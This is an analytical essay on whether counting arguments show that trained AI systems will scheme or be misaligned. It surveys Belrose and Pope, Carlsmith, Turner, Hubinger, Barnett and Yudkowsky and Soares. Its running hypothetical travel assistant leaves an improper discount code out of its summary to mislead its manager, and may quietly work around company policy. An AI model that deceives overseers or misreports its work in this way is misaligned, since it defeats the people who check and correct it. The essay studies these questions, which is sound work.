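For *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Caballero, Gupta and colleagues trained a network to add two four-digit numbers. Belrose and Pope use this case to put numbers on the argument. Each number can take 10,000 values, from 0 to 9,999, so there are 100 million problems. The sums run from 0 to 19,998, so there are 19,999 possible answers. A function assigns one answer to every problem, which makes 19,999^100,000,000 functions, a number more than 430 million digits long. Belrose and Pope say the training set had 992 problems. Of all the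 functions, 19,999^99,999,008, or about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561, answer those 992 correctly.

Almost all of these functions are useless for addition. One picked at random has a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any particular unseen problem right, so on average it solves about 5,000 of the remaining 100 million. When Belrose and Pope tried to calculate the proportion of functions that would get more than half right, the result was too small for their high-precision software to represent. Networks do learn addition from 992 examples, which they would not do if training picked evenly among the functions that fit.

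Counting functions also leads to a wrong prediction about network size. Larger networks can compute more functions, and most of the additional ones do badly on new examples, so by this reasoning larger networks should do worse on them. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually do better, and never do worse if developers adjust the training settings to the width.

Real networks can compute the bad functions, so the count can't be saved by taking those functions out of T. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. They trained networks to sort points in a spiral pattern into two classes, and spoiled some of the networks by also rewarding them for wrong answers on a separate set of points. The spoiled networks sorted the training points almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on test points, where guessing would get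 50. Ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent. On photographs of house numbers, a spoiled network scored 28.2 per cent on test images and an ordinary one 97.1, although both were perfect on the training images.

Huang and colleagues also looked for spoiled networks close to the path the parameters took during ordinary training, and found them near every point they tried. They attribute the success of ordinary training mainly to volume. The parameters of a good solution can change a fair amount before the network starts to misclassify its training examples, whereas a spoiled solution fails after a small change. With many parameters, a modest difference in width becomes a huge difference in volume. A region twice as wide in each of 100 directions has 2^100 times the volume, so a search is far more likely to end up in it. Some defenders of counting arguments conclude that one should count parameter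 settings or programs instead of functions.

This does not mean that training favours whatever works best on new data. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on 1 per cent, 10 per cent and all of a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. All three networks fitted the smallest set of 600 digits, but training on those 600 alone never produced a network like the two trained on more data, which did better. Measured on the small set, the poor solutions took up far more volume than the good ones. Adding data shrank both, but it shrank the poor ones faster. There were exceptions in spiral classification and one arithmetic task, where training sometimes found solutions with less volume than the better ones. Estimates of volume in so many dimensions are also rough.

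The result of training also depends on the starting parameters. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) describes starting parameters from which ordinary training fits the training data perfectly but does badly on new data. The researchers could construct them without the correct labels, for instance by training on random labels first. So Belrose and Pope are right that m is nothing like a count of functions, but whether m favours the function developers want depends on the data and the training method.

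### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace the failure to the principle of indifference. The principle seems sensible because it works for coins and dice, but this is poor evidence for a general rule because people choose those objects for their fairness. Manufacturers build dice so that each face comes up a sixth of the time, and if ordinary coins were unfair, people would use something else to make random choices.

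Even with dice, the probabilities depend on how one describes the outcomes. If dice were equally likely to come to rest in any orientation, they would often end up balanced on an edge or a corner. One can also divide the outcomes of anything into "it happens" and "it doesn't", and conclude that every event has a 50 per cent chance. Belrose and Pope say that such contradictions have led most philosophers to reject the principle.

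A critical post on LessWrong from May 2026 makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. Take a circle with a radius of 1 and draw inside it a triangle with three equal sides and all its corners on the circle. A chord is a straight line between two points on the circle. If somebody draws a chord at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle? There are at least three reasonable ways to work this out:

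1. Pick both ends of the chord at random on the circle, and turn the triangle so that one corner sits at one end. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its other end lands on the arc opposite. The probability is 1/3.
2. Pick a radius at random and a random point along it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. Chords nearer the centre are longer, and the triangle's sides lie at a distance of 1/2 from the centre, so the chord is longer than a side if the point falls in the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
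3. Pick a random point anywhere inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint falls inside a smaller circle of radius 1/2. The small circle has an area of π/4 and the large one an area of π, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method spreads the probability evenly, but over different possibilities. Spreading it along a radius puts half of it within a distance of 1/2 from the centre, while spreading it over the area puts only a quarter there, because there is less area near the middle. The question has no answer until somebody specifies how to draw the chord.

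The same happens with a list of the travel assistant's possible goals. If the list is "the cheapest trip the company would accept", "the cheapest trip by any means" and "the manager's approval", one goal in three is acceptable. But if we divide the acceptable goal into three versions, one with a slight preference for morning flights, one with a slight preference for direct flights and one with neither, three goals in five are acceptable. A pessimist could just as well divide "by any means" into twenty kinds of trick. These divisions change nothing about the assistant or its training, and we can't tell from the list alone which division matches how training works.

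The post's author does not think that all counting arguments are bad, and accepts that ignorance is a reason to be uncertain about what future systems will want. The author objects to treating that ignorance as grounds for a confident prediction of disaster. This objection is limited, because Bertrand's three answers all lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and a defender of counting could likewise argue that every reasonable measure gives good goals a tiny share. The paradox does not refute this, but the defender must still say which measures are reasonable and why, and "most goals are bad" does not explain that.

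### Whether a goal is a separate part of the system

Some philosophers try to rescue the principle of indifference by restricting it. Michael Huemer proposes applying it only to whatever is fundamental in explaining the outcome. If goals are a separate part of an AI and cause everything it does, one could then spread probability evenly over goals without also spreading it over behaviour. The counting argument for scheming would survive, while the counting argument for overfitting would still fail. Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's view, but they also argue against the view of goals that this defence needs, which they call goal realism. Their own view, which they call goal reductionism, is that goals only summarise behaviour.

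Belrose and Pope see no reason to expect training to cleanly separate an AI's goal from the engine that pursues it. They argue, among other things, that this design would be inefficient. An engine that could serve any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal, and it couldn't take shortcuts suited to its actual task. Developers generally get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from reusable modules.

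They also argue that an objective inside a system need not be what the whole system pursues. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation, estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With enough candidate plans, it would find ones that exploit flaws in the estimate, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate, but it would not begin blackmailing administrators or hacking its own server. This is a good objection to the idea that any inner objective leads to scheming. However, a planner that cancels surgery to avoid lawsuits still isn't doing what the hospital intended.

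Belrose and Pope's last example comes from biology. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection could not determine whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, since snapping at either catches the same flies. He saw this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think he wrongly assumed that the frog has a precise inner goal for selection to determine. In their view, evolution and gradient descent need only produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and such systems aim at the right things in every sense that matters in practice. One commenter disputed this, citing the fall in fertility to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and 1.0 in China.

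Carlsmith doubts that goals are only summaries of behaviour. A person who buys a ticket to New York because she wants to go there has a representation of that aim, which helps explain the purchase. If an AI plans in the same way, its goals will explain its behaviour in a fairly strong sense. But this view does not imply that training picks goals evenly from a list, and someone who rejects it can still worry about the discount code. Belrose and Pope themselves say it is an open question which of a system's learned patterns will have more influence in unfamiliar situations, such as when the travel assistant finds its first improper code.

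### Carlsmith's reply and Turner's memo

Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope in a comment. He welcomed the challenge and granted that his hazy argument is not very rigorous, but he didn't think the overfitting example should reassure him much. He asked readers to imagine that Bob ate at a restaurant on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. With no other information about Bob, it seems right to put a high probability on Chinese food. Bob also chose, on another day, among a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and he played golf. Someone counting the options would have expected him to see a film, but Carlsmith didn't see why Bob's choice of golf should lead anyone to conclude that he probably avoided Chinese food.

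A calculation with invented starting odds shows how much this reply establishes. Suppose Bob always uses the same method, and is equally likely to pick a venue at random or to pick a type of venue at random first. The chance that he ate Chinese food is 1,000/1,101 under the first method and 1/3 under the second, or about 62 per cent overall. The chance that he played golf is 100/1,101 if he picks by venue and 1/3 if he picks by type, so learning that he played golf makes it much more likely that he picks by type. The chance of Chinese food then falls to about 46 per cent. Carlsmith is right that the possibility keeps substantial weight after the count fails once. But if Bob kept surprising people in this way, the figure would approach 1/3, and the number of Chinese restaurants would no longer affect it. That 1/3 comes from an even split between three types of food, which applies the principle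 of indifference again to a shorter list.

Carlsmith admits that, before anyone had tested large networks, the hazy argument would have given overfitting a substantial probability, and he thinks this would have been reasonable at the time. He also asks what his critics would use instead of indifference. If one of a town's thousand residents is a murderer and nobody knows anything else, it seems sensible to give any particular resident about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the murderer, and anyone who rules out all such reasoning has to explain why.

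Overfitting could also matter by revealing a bias that works against schemers. Carlsmith finds this more interesting, but he wants to know what the bias is. It could favor systems that behave alike on old and new data, but a schemer pursues the same goal on both. It could favor simplicity, but then people would have to settle whether schemers are simple. One of the two critics answered that the hazy argument has much the same structure as the strict one, since both assume a nearly even spread over the possible results of training, and that this assumption is at least explicit in the strict one.

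In March 2024, Alex Turner published a memo supporting Belrose and Pope, which he had written for a retreat after reading a draft of their essay. Turner's own theorems about power-seeking count permutations of reward functions. He calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" because he wrote two papers of them, and says he misdirected thousands of hours to proving such theorems. He thinks the well-known counting arguments provide roughly no evidence that merely training ever larger models on text and then lightly adjusting them with human feedback will produce schemers. He says these arguments count the wrong things. A repaired version would have to estimate how much of the space of parameter settings leads to scheming, and he doubts that anyone understands networks well enough to do that.

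Turner does not argue that alignment is easy, and he excludes systems that developers deliberately train to pursue goals autonomously. The argument from problem-solving is mainly about such systems. A travel assistant that compares sites, works around obstacles and completes bookings without help has had more than a light adjustment, so Turner's memo has little bearing on it.

### How far the critique carries over

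The objection to indifference applies in full to anyone who infers P(M) from the claim that most goals are misaligned. That inference is also weaker in one respect than Carlsmith's strict argument, because he compares only models that would do well in training. A count of all possible goals includes many that would never get an assistant through training unless it schemed. Anyone who reasons this way therefore replaces T with a much larger set, in addition to replacing m with a count.

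The overfitting parallel applies less fully. The evidence concerns how networks handle new examples, usually ones that resemble the old. If the company tested its assistant on a thousand fresh bookings, none involving an improper code, an assistant that would use such a code and hide it could still get perfect marks. Belrose and Pope also cite John Miller and colleagues, who found that performance in training predicts performance on tests that look fairly different, across many tasks and types of network. This makes success in unfamiliar conditions more likely in general. But those tests relied on somebody knowing the right answers and being able to see the network's mistakes, and a manager can't see the mistake if the summary leaves out the code.

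In another respect, the parallel is more encouraging about ordinary misalignment than about scheming. The company could add bookings with improper codes to the training data and penalise the assistant for using them. That would make it harder for the wrong goals to fit the data, much as extra digits shrank the poor solutions for Fan and colleagues. A schemer would behave well on the added bookings too, so they would not rule it out. Even for ordinary misalignment, the remedy works only where the company has thought of the problem, and a record with no improper codes resembles the 600 digits more than the 60,000.

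Belrose and Pope go further and claim that deep learning has a strong bias towards networks that generalise in the way humans want, since it would not be economically useful otherwise. A commenter objected that developers have become good at guessing how a network will generalise, and that they collect different data and try again when it goes wrong. On this view, the bias itself has nothing to do with what humans want. If the commenter is right, deep learning's good record depends partly on developers noticing and correcting mistakes, so it offers less reassurance about mistakes that a system has a reason to conceal.

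Some of Belrose and Pope's reasons apply only to scheming. They suggest that chains of if-then reasoning are hard for networks that work like collections of shallow ones. They also suggest that networks are biased against functions whose outputs change sharply in response to small changes in input, as a schemer's would when it noticed a chance to escape. An assistant that simply wants low fares needs neither such a chain of reasoning nor a sudden change. It looks for discounts both during and after training. The estimate of 0.1 per cent or less is also for scheming, so it can't serve as a value for P(M).

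The critique also does not affect support for the misalignment premise that isn't a count, such as records showing that managers gave higher marks to summaries that left out awkward facts. Removing a bad reason for a high P(M) does not make P(M) low. In the example of the thousand goals, without the count, the chance of an acceptable goal could still be 1 per cent, 67 per cent or 1 in 20,000. Choosing between these figures requires finding out which goals the company's training method favours.

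## Whether the narrow-target claim is a count

The narrow-target claim has two parts, that few possible goals are acceptable and that training is too imprecise to hit them. Only the first looks like a count, so a defender could give up counting and still argue that developers will miss the target.

### Complex and fragile values

The claim grew out of the ideas that human values are complex and that they are fragile, which LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* defines. Human values are complex if no short set of rules sums them up or, more exactly, if they have high Kolmogorov complexity, which means that even the shortest computer program that describes them is long. They are fragile if leaving out a small part leads to results that most people would reject. For example, an AI that shared all our values except the love of novelty might have everyone replay a single best experience for ever.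 The wiki compares this to dialling a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't connect you to someone 90 per cent like your friend.

In *IABIED Book Review*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, McAleese (2026) quotes another case from Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile*. In this case, an AI shares all our values except the value we place on conscious experience. It goes on making real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this is possible.

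A goal's complexity is how much its description must contain, and its fragility is how badly a near miss turns out. A long shopping list is complex but not fragile, since forgetting the mustard doesn't ruin the dinner. The narrow-target claim needs both, because even a goal with a long description is a wide target if most near misses would be acceptable. *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sums up the traditional case for worry in these terms and then raises the question in its title. The answer has to be a degree, which the words "complex" and "fragile" don't specify.

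Neither idea concerns how an AI gets its goals. Yudkowsky's 2016 article *Complexity of value* states the thesis for an AI that must act well "without further looking at humans". Its preferences must contain all the data it needs by the time its makers finish it, and that is a lot of data. The makers might try to write the data by hand, which seems hopeless, or a training process might extract it from billions of pages of human writing. The thesis is equally true in both cases, so it can't show whether training will succeed.

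### A small target and a poor aim

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". McAleese traces their confidence mainly to two beliefs: that human values are a tiny part of the space of possible goals, and that current methods of training goals into AI are unreliable. If both are true, training is unlikely to give an AI human values. He also attributes to them the belief that the problem resembles launching a space probe, where engineers often can't repair a mistake after the launch.

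McAleese finds it puzzling at first that Yudkowsky and Soares are almost certain an AI's preferences will be bad, since they also call those preferences practically impossible to predict. He answers that nobody can predict a lottery's winning number, yet anyone can confidently predict that a particular ticket will lose. A defender of Yudkowsky's essay had used the same comparison years earlier, in the discussion headed *What is human morals and metamorals?*, and summed it up as "big space, small target, poor aim".

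The comparison works for lotteries because the organisers take great care to make every result equally likely. A player who chooses 6 numbers out of 49 has 13,983,816 possible tickets to choose from. If she could fill in her ticket after watching the draw, there would still be only one winning combination, but she would pick it every time. A real player has no way to aim for the winning combination, so the comparison applies to AI training only if training does almost nothing to steer a model toward its target.

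The phone number example is open to the same objection. Only one ten-digit number in ten billion reaches your friend, but you get through nearly every time because you know the number. A reader raised a similar objection in the early discussion, writing that "vast majority" needs an appropriate measure. If two equally probable mutations compete and one wipes out the other, the reader argued, the winner deserves far more weight.

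In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that learning from human writing makes an AI more inclined to care about the things people care about, but they don't think it helps much. They suggest the improvement is like making the task easier for a million monkeys trying to type the collected works of Shakespeare. If the monkeys only have to produce the first act of *Hamlet*, and each typing error is corrected to the nearest real word, success becomes astronomically more likely but is still astronomically unlikely.

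A monkey with 27 keys, for the letters and a space, has about 1 chance in 5.8 × 10^25 of typing "to be or not to be" in its first 18 strokes, assuming every key is equally likely at each stroke. A careless human typist who gets each character right 99 per cent of the time has an 83 per cent chance. The number of wrong strings is the same for both, so the difference comes from how they type.

But the length of the text matters. If the typist has to produce 40,000 characters without an error, her chance falls to about 1 in 4 × 10^174. A typist who makes one error per million characters has a 96 per cent chance. So hitting a complex and fragile target requires great precision, and a process that looks reliable in short tests may be far too unreliable to hit it. This is a good argument, and it doesn't treat all texts as equally likely, but it needs an error rate, which has to come from watching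 typists.

It also treats the errors as independent. If the travel assistant learns "what the company would accept" as a single idea, it may get thousands of details all right or all wrong. Multiplying the chances for each detail would then give the wrong answer.

Yudkowsky and Soares then give a reason that isn't a count. They think a complicated tangle of machinery drives present AIs, not the human words these systems have learned, and they cite chatbots that seem to put effort into keeping psychotic people psychotic. They conclude that "caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target". Their description of the machinery is a claim about what training builds, so the monkeys have no bearing on it, but evidence about AI systems can support or weaken it.

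### How many bits training supplies

People sometimes put the claim in terms of information. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, if both answers are equally likely beforehand. A goal that takes 1,000 bits to specify is one of 2^1000 possibilities, so a blind choice finds it with probability 2^-1000, or about 1 in 10^301. If training settles k of the 1,000 questions correctly and leaves the rest to chance, then:

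P(intended goal) = 2^-(1000 − k)

The chance of success is 1 in 1,024 when k is 990, and success is certain when k is 1,000. The size of the target determines the figure of 1,000, but the probability depends just as much on k.

When a manager picks the better of two summaries during training, the choice carries at most one bit, so 100,000 choices could carry a hundred times as much information as the goal requires. But most of that information may be about something else. A choice reveals nothing about the assistant's goal if every goal it might have would lead to the same summaries. Similarly, a million bookings that involve no improper discount code give no information about whether to use one.

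Information from training can also favour the wrong goal. If managers regularly prefer summaries that leave out awkward facts, each further choice makes it clearer that pleasing the manager is the way to score well. The chance of getting the intended goal could then be lower than under a blind choice. So the useful quantity is the number of bits that favour the intended goal over its rivals, and nobody can work out that number from the size of the training set.

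### Whether a model that knows human values acts on them

The figure of 1,000 bits assumes that training starts with nothing. A model trained on most of what people have published already has a detailed picture of what they want. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should make Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger, all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, less pessimistic.

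According to Barnett, they worried that it would be hard to write an explicit function that ranks outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would, and hard to make an AI care about that function. He cites their older stories, such as Yudkowsky's about a genie that gets a man's mother out of a building by throwing her out of it, and Soares's about Mickey Mouse's broom, which floods the room after being ordered to fill a cauldron. OpenAI's GPT-4 usually did what people meant, and anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good. Barnett takes this as strong evidence that the explicit function was easier to get than they had suggested. He does not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

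In the replies to Barnett's post, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He thinks the hard part is shaping what it prefers, and that complexity matters because developers must get something large and detailed into its preferences by an unreliable method, which is harder and more dangerous than getting a single bit in.

Bensinger had made a related point in an earlier essay, which Barnett quotes. He argued that programmers can't simply tell an AI to adopt friendly values once it is clever enough to understand them, because they have to code that instruction too, and nothing inside the machine knows what they mean by it. Barnett thinks readers misremember this essay, in which the AI cares very much about the flawed goal its programmers gave it. Bensinger has also said that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle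 language as well as GPT-4 does so early, and that the surprise changed some of their models of AI.

The dispute about who predicted what is hard to settle and matters less here than whether knowledge of human values makes the target easier to hit. One participant in the discussion suggested that this knowledge makes the necessary message very short: "call GPT and ask it what's good". Another answered that "dial a random phone number and ask" is just as short and solves nothing. Others thought the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone lacks context and can't follow the AI's reasoning, while knowledge inside a model is available at every step.

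One participant gave a more exact version, writing that the goal's complexity should be measured relative to what the model already knows. Suppose a model has a million concepts, and one of them is "what the company would accept". Picking it out takes about 20 bits, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. Training would then need to supply 20 useful bits instead of 1,000, and even a blind choice would succeed once in a million tries. On this view, the complexity of human values hardly matters once a model has learned them.

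McAleese describes a related idea, that human values may be a "natural abstraction", a concept like "tree" or "fairness" that very different learners arrive at because it summarises so much detail. If so, the number of good goals is unchanged, but learning reaches them much more often. This reply is therefore about how likely learning is to find a good goal, though people often present it as a reply about how many good goals there are.

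A capable model also has the rival concepts, which is a difficulty for the optimists. "What the manager will approve" is also one concept in a million, so it too takes about 20 bits to pick out. Learning about people makes it possible for a model to acquire either goal, and the travel assistant that hides the discount code needs to understand its manager at least as well as the honest one does. Knowledge therefore removes a reason to think that a model can't acquire the intended goal, but it doesn't show that training will produce that goal rather than a similar one.

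Defenders of Barnett's side reply that a model's behaviour is also evidence. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett grants that GPT-4 might be faking its ethics, but finds it more plausible that good behaviour generalises to new cases, as many other learned abilities do. He adds that this doesn't immediately imply that smarter systems will be easy to align. In the discussion of his longer post, one participant asked people who say that such models only predict our preferences how they know this, and what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

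Vojta Kovarik, who sympathises with Yudkowsky's side, thinks current language models do care about our preferences, and that the problem was always to make powerful systems care robustly. Such systems must not care too much about other things, and their concern for our preferences has to extend correctly to new situations and survive much stronger optimisation. As a test, he says he would become more optimistic if developers could build models that users can't talk out of their rules, without adding outside filters. Neither side is counting goals here; they disagree about how precise training is.

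Carlsmith's view falls between these. He wrote *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* as a reply to the book, shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic. In it, he notes that models learn concepts such as honesty very early in their development, and he thinks this makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. He still finds it quite plausible that AIs built with current techniques will have strange motives, so he asks how much strangeness would be safe.

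### How wide the target is

The answer depends on which target developers need to hit. Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI pursuing long-term outcomes with enormous power needs almost exactly the right values. Yudkowsky calls such a system a sovereign, meaning one that people could safely leave to run the future without ever correcting it. Everything in *Value is Fragile* applies to a sovereign, but Carlsmith doesn't think anybody should be trying to build one.

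He would aim for AIs that follow instructions safely, and he expects that target to tolerate more error because recognising something is easier than maximising it. An image model may sort new photographs of cats well enough to be useful, even if it identifies cats in a way no human does and is open to tricks that wouldn't fool a person. Small oddities in its concept of a cat would matter much more if someone searched for the image it rates as most cat-like. An AI that rejects dishonest actions is doing something closer to sorting photographs than to searching for that image.

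Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that recommended the same behaviour throughout training. The second AI has missed the exact target, but it may still be honest in every situation it meets, just as two honest people can disagree about strange hypothetical cases and both be trustworthy at work. Carlsmith acknowledges that the difference makes the second AI harder to predict.

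Another possible target is corrigibility, which means that an AI lets its developers switch it off or change its goals, whatever else it wants. Corrigibility is much simpler to describe than all of human value, but that doesn't guarantee that training can reach it. One participant in the replies to Barnett argued that such attitudes aren't in the training data because they are not ordinary human values. Another answered that people constantly talk about doing what someone else asks. Their disagreement was about what the data contains, which can't be settled by how short the description is.

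The misalignment premise concerns an even wider target. It is false of any system whose goals give it no motive to deceive its developers, and many such systems are nothing like us. A travel assistant might have no sense of humour, like airports with long runways, and strongly dislike misleading its manager. It would report the discount code, even though putting it in charge of the universe would be disastrous.

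Even an AI with perfect human values, the smallest target, could have a motive to deceive. Carlsmith points out that the usual argument for expecting AI to seize power applies about as well to an AI with perfect long-term values, which would still take power, though it would use it well. An assistant with ideal values might decide that its company's travel policy was unjust and quietly work around it. So even if everyone agreed that perfect human values are rare, we could infer little from that about how rare it is for a system to have no motive to deceive.

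This seems to favour the critics, since the argument from problem-solving needs only a motive to deceive, and the best-known statements about narrowness concern something else. Carlsmith makes a similar complaint about the book. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares too often show only that an AI's motives won't extend perfectly to every situation, when they need to show that the motives fail dangerously in the situations the AI will actually face.

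But Soares could fairly reply that the wide target shrinks as the system becomes more capable. Companies want AI that carries out long tasks, and a system working on a long task will often find its developers in the way. Its honesty then has to withstand its own search for ways around it. Researchers call the usual failure the "nearest unblocked neighbour", in which a system blocked from one bad route takes the closest one still open. If the assistant's version of honesty forbids only false statements, the assistant can leave the code out of the summary without saying anything false. The difference between honesty and schmonesty, which was harmless before, now matters on the long tasks that companies want AI to do.

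The strength of the motive matters as well as its content. An assistant that slightly dislikes misleading people may decide to do it for a third off the fare. If the company makes the dislike absolute, the assistant may refuse to summarise anything, since any summary leaves something out. Carlsmith expects developers will need to find a weight between these extremes. He also takes seriously the possibility that obedience is unnatural for an advanced mind, which may tend to want independence.

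He thinks all of these are real problems, but observes that they would arise even for an AI with entirely human concepts, because they come from the conflict between pursuing an outcome hard and accepting limits on how to pursue it. That seems right, so Soares's reply depends on how hard the system searches and what options it has, not on how rare human values are among possible goals. A rough version of honesty can be enough for a booking assistant with one manager and a few websites, but a system with a thousand ways to mislead people needs a much better one.

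Barnett quotes a remark by Yudkowsky that fits this reading. Yudkowsky says that by "difficult" he means that "please don't disassemble literally everyone with probability roughly 1" already asks too much of current techniques, and that he isn't talking about getting an AI to share exact human values. If developers can't meet even that request, the problem is mostly with their techniques.

### When the claim is a count

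One way to tell which claim someone is making is to ask whether better training would change the conclusion. If a person argues directly from the rarity of good goals to the likelihood of bad ones, no fact about training can change the conclusion. The argument is then a count, and the objections to the principle of indifference apply in full. The lottery and monkey comparisons are arguments of this kind. The phrase "no matter how it was trained" also suggests a count, because defending it any other way would require showing that every possible training method fails, and neither comparison shows that.

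The claim is about precision if it means that training makes errors too large for the resulting system to be honest. The size of the target still matters, as the length of the text did for the typist, but only relative to an error rate that someone has to measure. This version can support the misalignment premise without a count, but it applies less widely than the original claim, since it holds only for particular methods and for systems with particular abilities. After setting out both sides, McAleese finds the book's arguments somewhat more convincing than the replies, but says he isn't sure.

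A claim about precision can still depend on counting. Suppose the company knows that training will leave its assistant's goal slightly off, but not in which direction. Someone who assumes that all directions are equally likely, and then notes how few are harmless, is applying the principle of indifference to errors instead of goals. That calculation overstates the danger if training mostly produces assistants with a harmless preference for morning flights, and may understate it if training mostly produces assistants that want the manager's approval.

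## Weighting goals by what training favours

A defender of the misalignment premise can accept that training doesn't treat all goals alike and still try to estimate P(M). She weights each goal by how strongly training favours it, and adds up the weights instead of counting the goals. Most proposals assume that training favours simple goals. In the usual version, a goal that takes k bits to describe gets a weight of 2^-k, so each extra bit halves the weight.

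Suppose again that a thousand goals would give the travel assistant a good training record, but the company intended only one. A plain count gives the intended goal a 0.1 per cent chance. Now suppose that the intended goal takes 10 bits to describe, each of the 999 rivals takes 20, and each extra bit halves a goal's weight. The intended goal then weighs as much as 1,024 rivals, so its chance is 1,024/(1,024 + 999), or about 51 per cent.

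The result changes greatly if we change which goals are simple. Suppose the intended goal takes 20 bits, one rival takes 10, and the other 998 rivals take 20 each. The intended goal's chance is then 1/(1 + 1,024 + 998), or about 0.05 per cent. The simple rival gets about 51 per cent, slightly more than the other 998 combined. If the simple rival took only 5 bits, it would get 97 per cent, and the number of other rivals would hardly matter.

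Every version of the example has a thousand goals, so the share found by counting stays at 0.1 per cent. When one simple rival has most of the weight, the case for pessimism no longer depends on how many bad goals there are, because we can identify the one to worry about. "The lowest price by any means" is a plausible simple rival for the travel assistant, because it leaves out the clause about what the company would accept. It is much harder to say whether that goal is also simpler inside a neural network.

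### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had used arguments of this kind in a talk, replied to Belrose and Pope in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He thinks their analogy with overfitting is wrong to count functions. He says he would never do that, and would instead count the programs or parameter settings that produce each function.

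Hubinger explains the difference with a puzzle in which some dots lie on a straight line, and a learner could either learn the line or memorise the dots. He says there are a great many ways to learn the line, because one can take the shortest program that draws it and add comments or other code that does nothing, and every version counts. He is answering the argument that memorising should win because there is only one way to learn the line, while a memoriser can do anything between the dots.

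The weights come from a thought experiment about a computer that reads its program from a tape of random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The chance that the tape starts with a particular program of k bits is 2^-k. Theorists call the resulting weights the universal prior, a prior being the probabilities someone assigns before seeing any evidence. It still applies the principle of indifference, but to single bits.

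The four-digit addition problem shows why this predicts that learners will generalise. A program that memorises 992 answers has to store over 14,000 bits, because each answer is one of 19,999 numbers and takes about 14.3 bits. A program that adds might need 200 bits. The memorising program can give any answers to the other problems, but this doesn't increase the total weight of memorisation, because each further answer multiplies the number of possible functions by 19,999 and divides the weight of each by the same number. The weighting therefore favours addition by a factor of nearly 2^14,000, even though almost all the functions that fit the data are useless.

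This answers the overfitting parallel well, but it doesn't yet show that training produces bad goals. It may give a reason to expect them in particular cases. If no improper discount code appears in the training data, "find the cheapest trip" fits the data as well as "find the cheapest trip, but don't use improper codes", and it is shorter. The bias towards simplicity that makes a network good at addition would then favour the assistant that uses the code. But if a model already has the concept "what the company would accept", the intended goal might be just as short.

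Some critics doubted that Hubinger had been counting parameter settings all along. In his talk he had said there is essentially only one model that wants exactly what its makers want, which he called a "Christ". A critic pointed out that no model is unique if we count parameter settings, because swapping two units in a network along with all their connections gives different parameters that compute the same function. A layer of 10 units has 3,628,800 such orderings. Hubinger answered that he had been explaining the idea at a very high level. A commenter on Turner's memo, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, agreed that people such as Hubinger do not endorse counting functions.

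### Whether the weights describe a neural network

Belrose replied that Hubinger's weights don't express indifference, because they favour short programs exponentially, which is a substantial assumption about which programs are likely. She accepted that this might be a disagreement about words. She objected more seriously that she saw no reason to expect reasoning about idealised computers to apply to neural networks. Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction that uses the universal prior, cannot run on any physical machine. She said she might even agree that it would lead to scheming, but she took that as a reason not to use it as a model of machine learning.

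Hubinger agreed that Solomonoff induction is wrong in many ways as a model of training. He had used it because it is easy to reason about, and he preferred priors that also limit how much computation a program can use. He still thought people needed some formal model to make sure that a word like "more" refers to anything. He compared such a model to software that checks proofs, which can catch a bad step but can't check whether the assumptions are true. Belrose thought that an obviously incorrect model was much worse than none.

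Belrose suggested starting from the neural network Gaussian process, which describes the functions that a very wide network computes when its parameters are random. Under fairly weak conditions, it gives more probability to functions whose outputs change slowly as their inputs change. Belrose thinks this counts against scheming, and she challenged Hubinger to build his argument on it. He replied that this was exactly the sort of counting argument he liked, but that connecting such low-level properties to something like deception is very hard.

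That difficulty is a problem for both Belrose and Hubinger. Belrose is right that "more parameter settings lead to scheming than to the intended goal" is an empirical claim that could easily be false, but it could also be true. We can't tell from a bias towards slowly changing functions whether the travel assistant has learned to want low fares or acceptable ones, because both goals can produce the same smooth behaviour on ordinary bookings. Hubinger said he had no airtight mathematical argument that deception is likely, and that he now expects more from experiments than from theory.

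Another commenter asked how a preference for simplicity explains why networks with more parameters generalise better. Hubinger answered that a larger network can run programs that need more computation. Speed then matters less and simplicity matters more, so training can find a simple program that a smaller network couldn't run. If this is right, larger models will tend to have simpler goals, which helps only if the intended goal is simple.

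Another commenter noticed that Hubinger's formal version assumed only one goal without a long-term aim could lead a model to try as hard for reward as a schemer would. But a model may represent many things that almost always accompany reward, and each of these possible goals adds weight to the models that don't scheme. Some of them might also be harmless without being exactly what the developers intended. Hubinger agreed that this was a simplification, but defended using simple formal models that are probably wrong to guard against confused reasoning.

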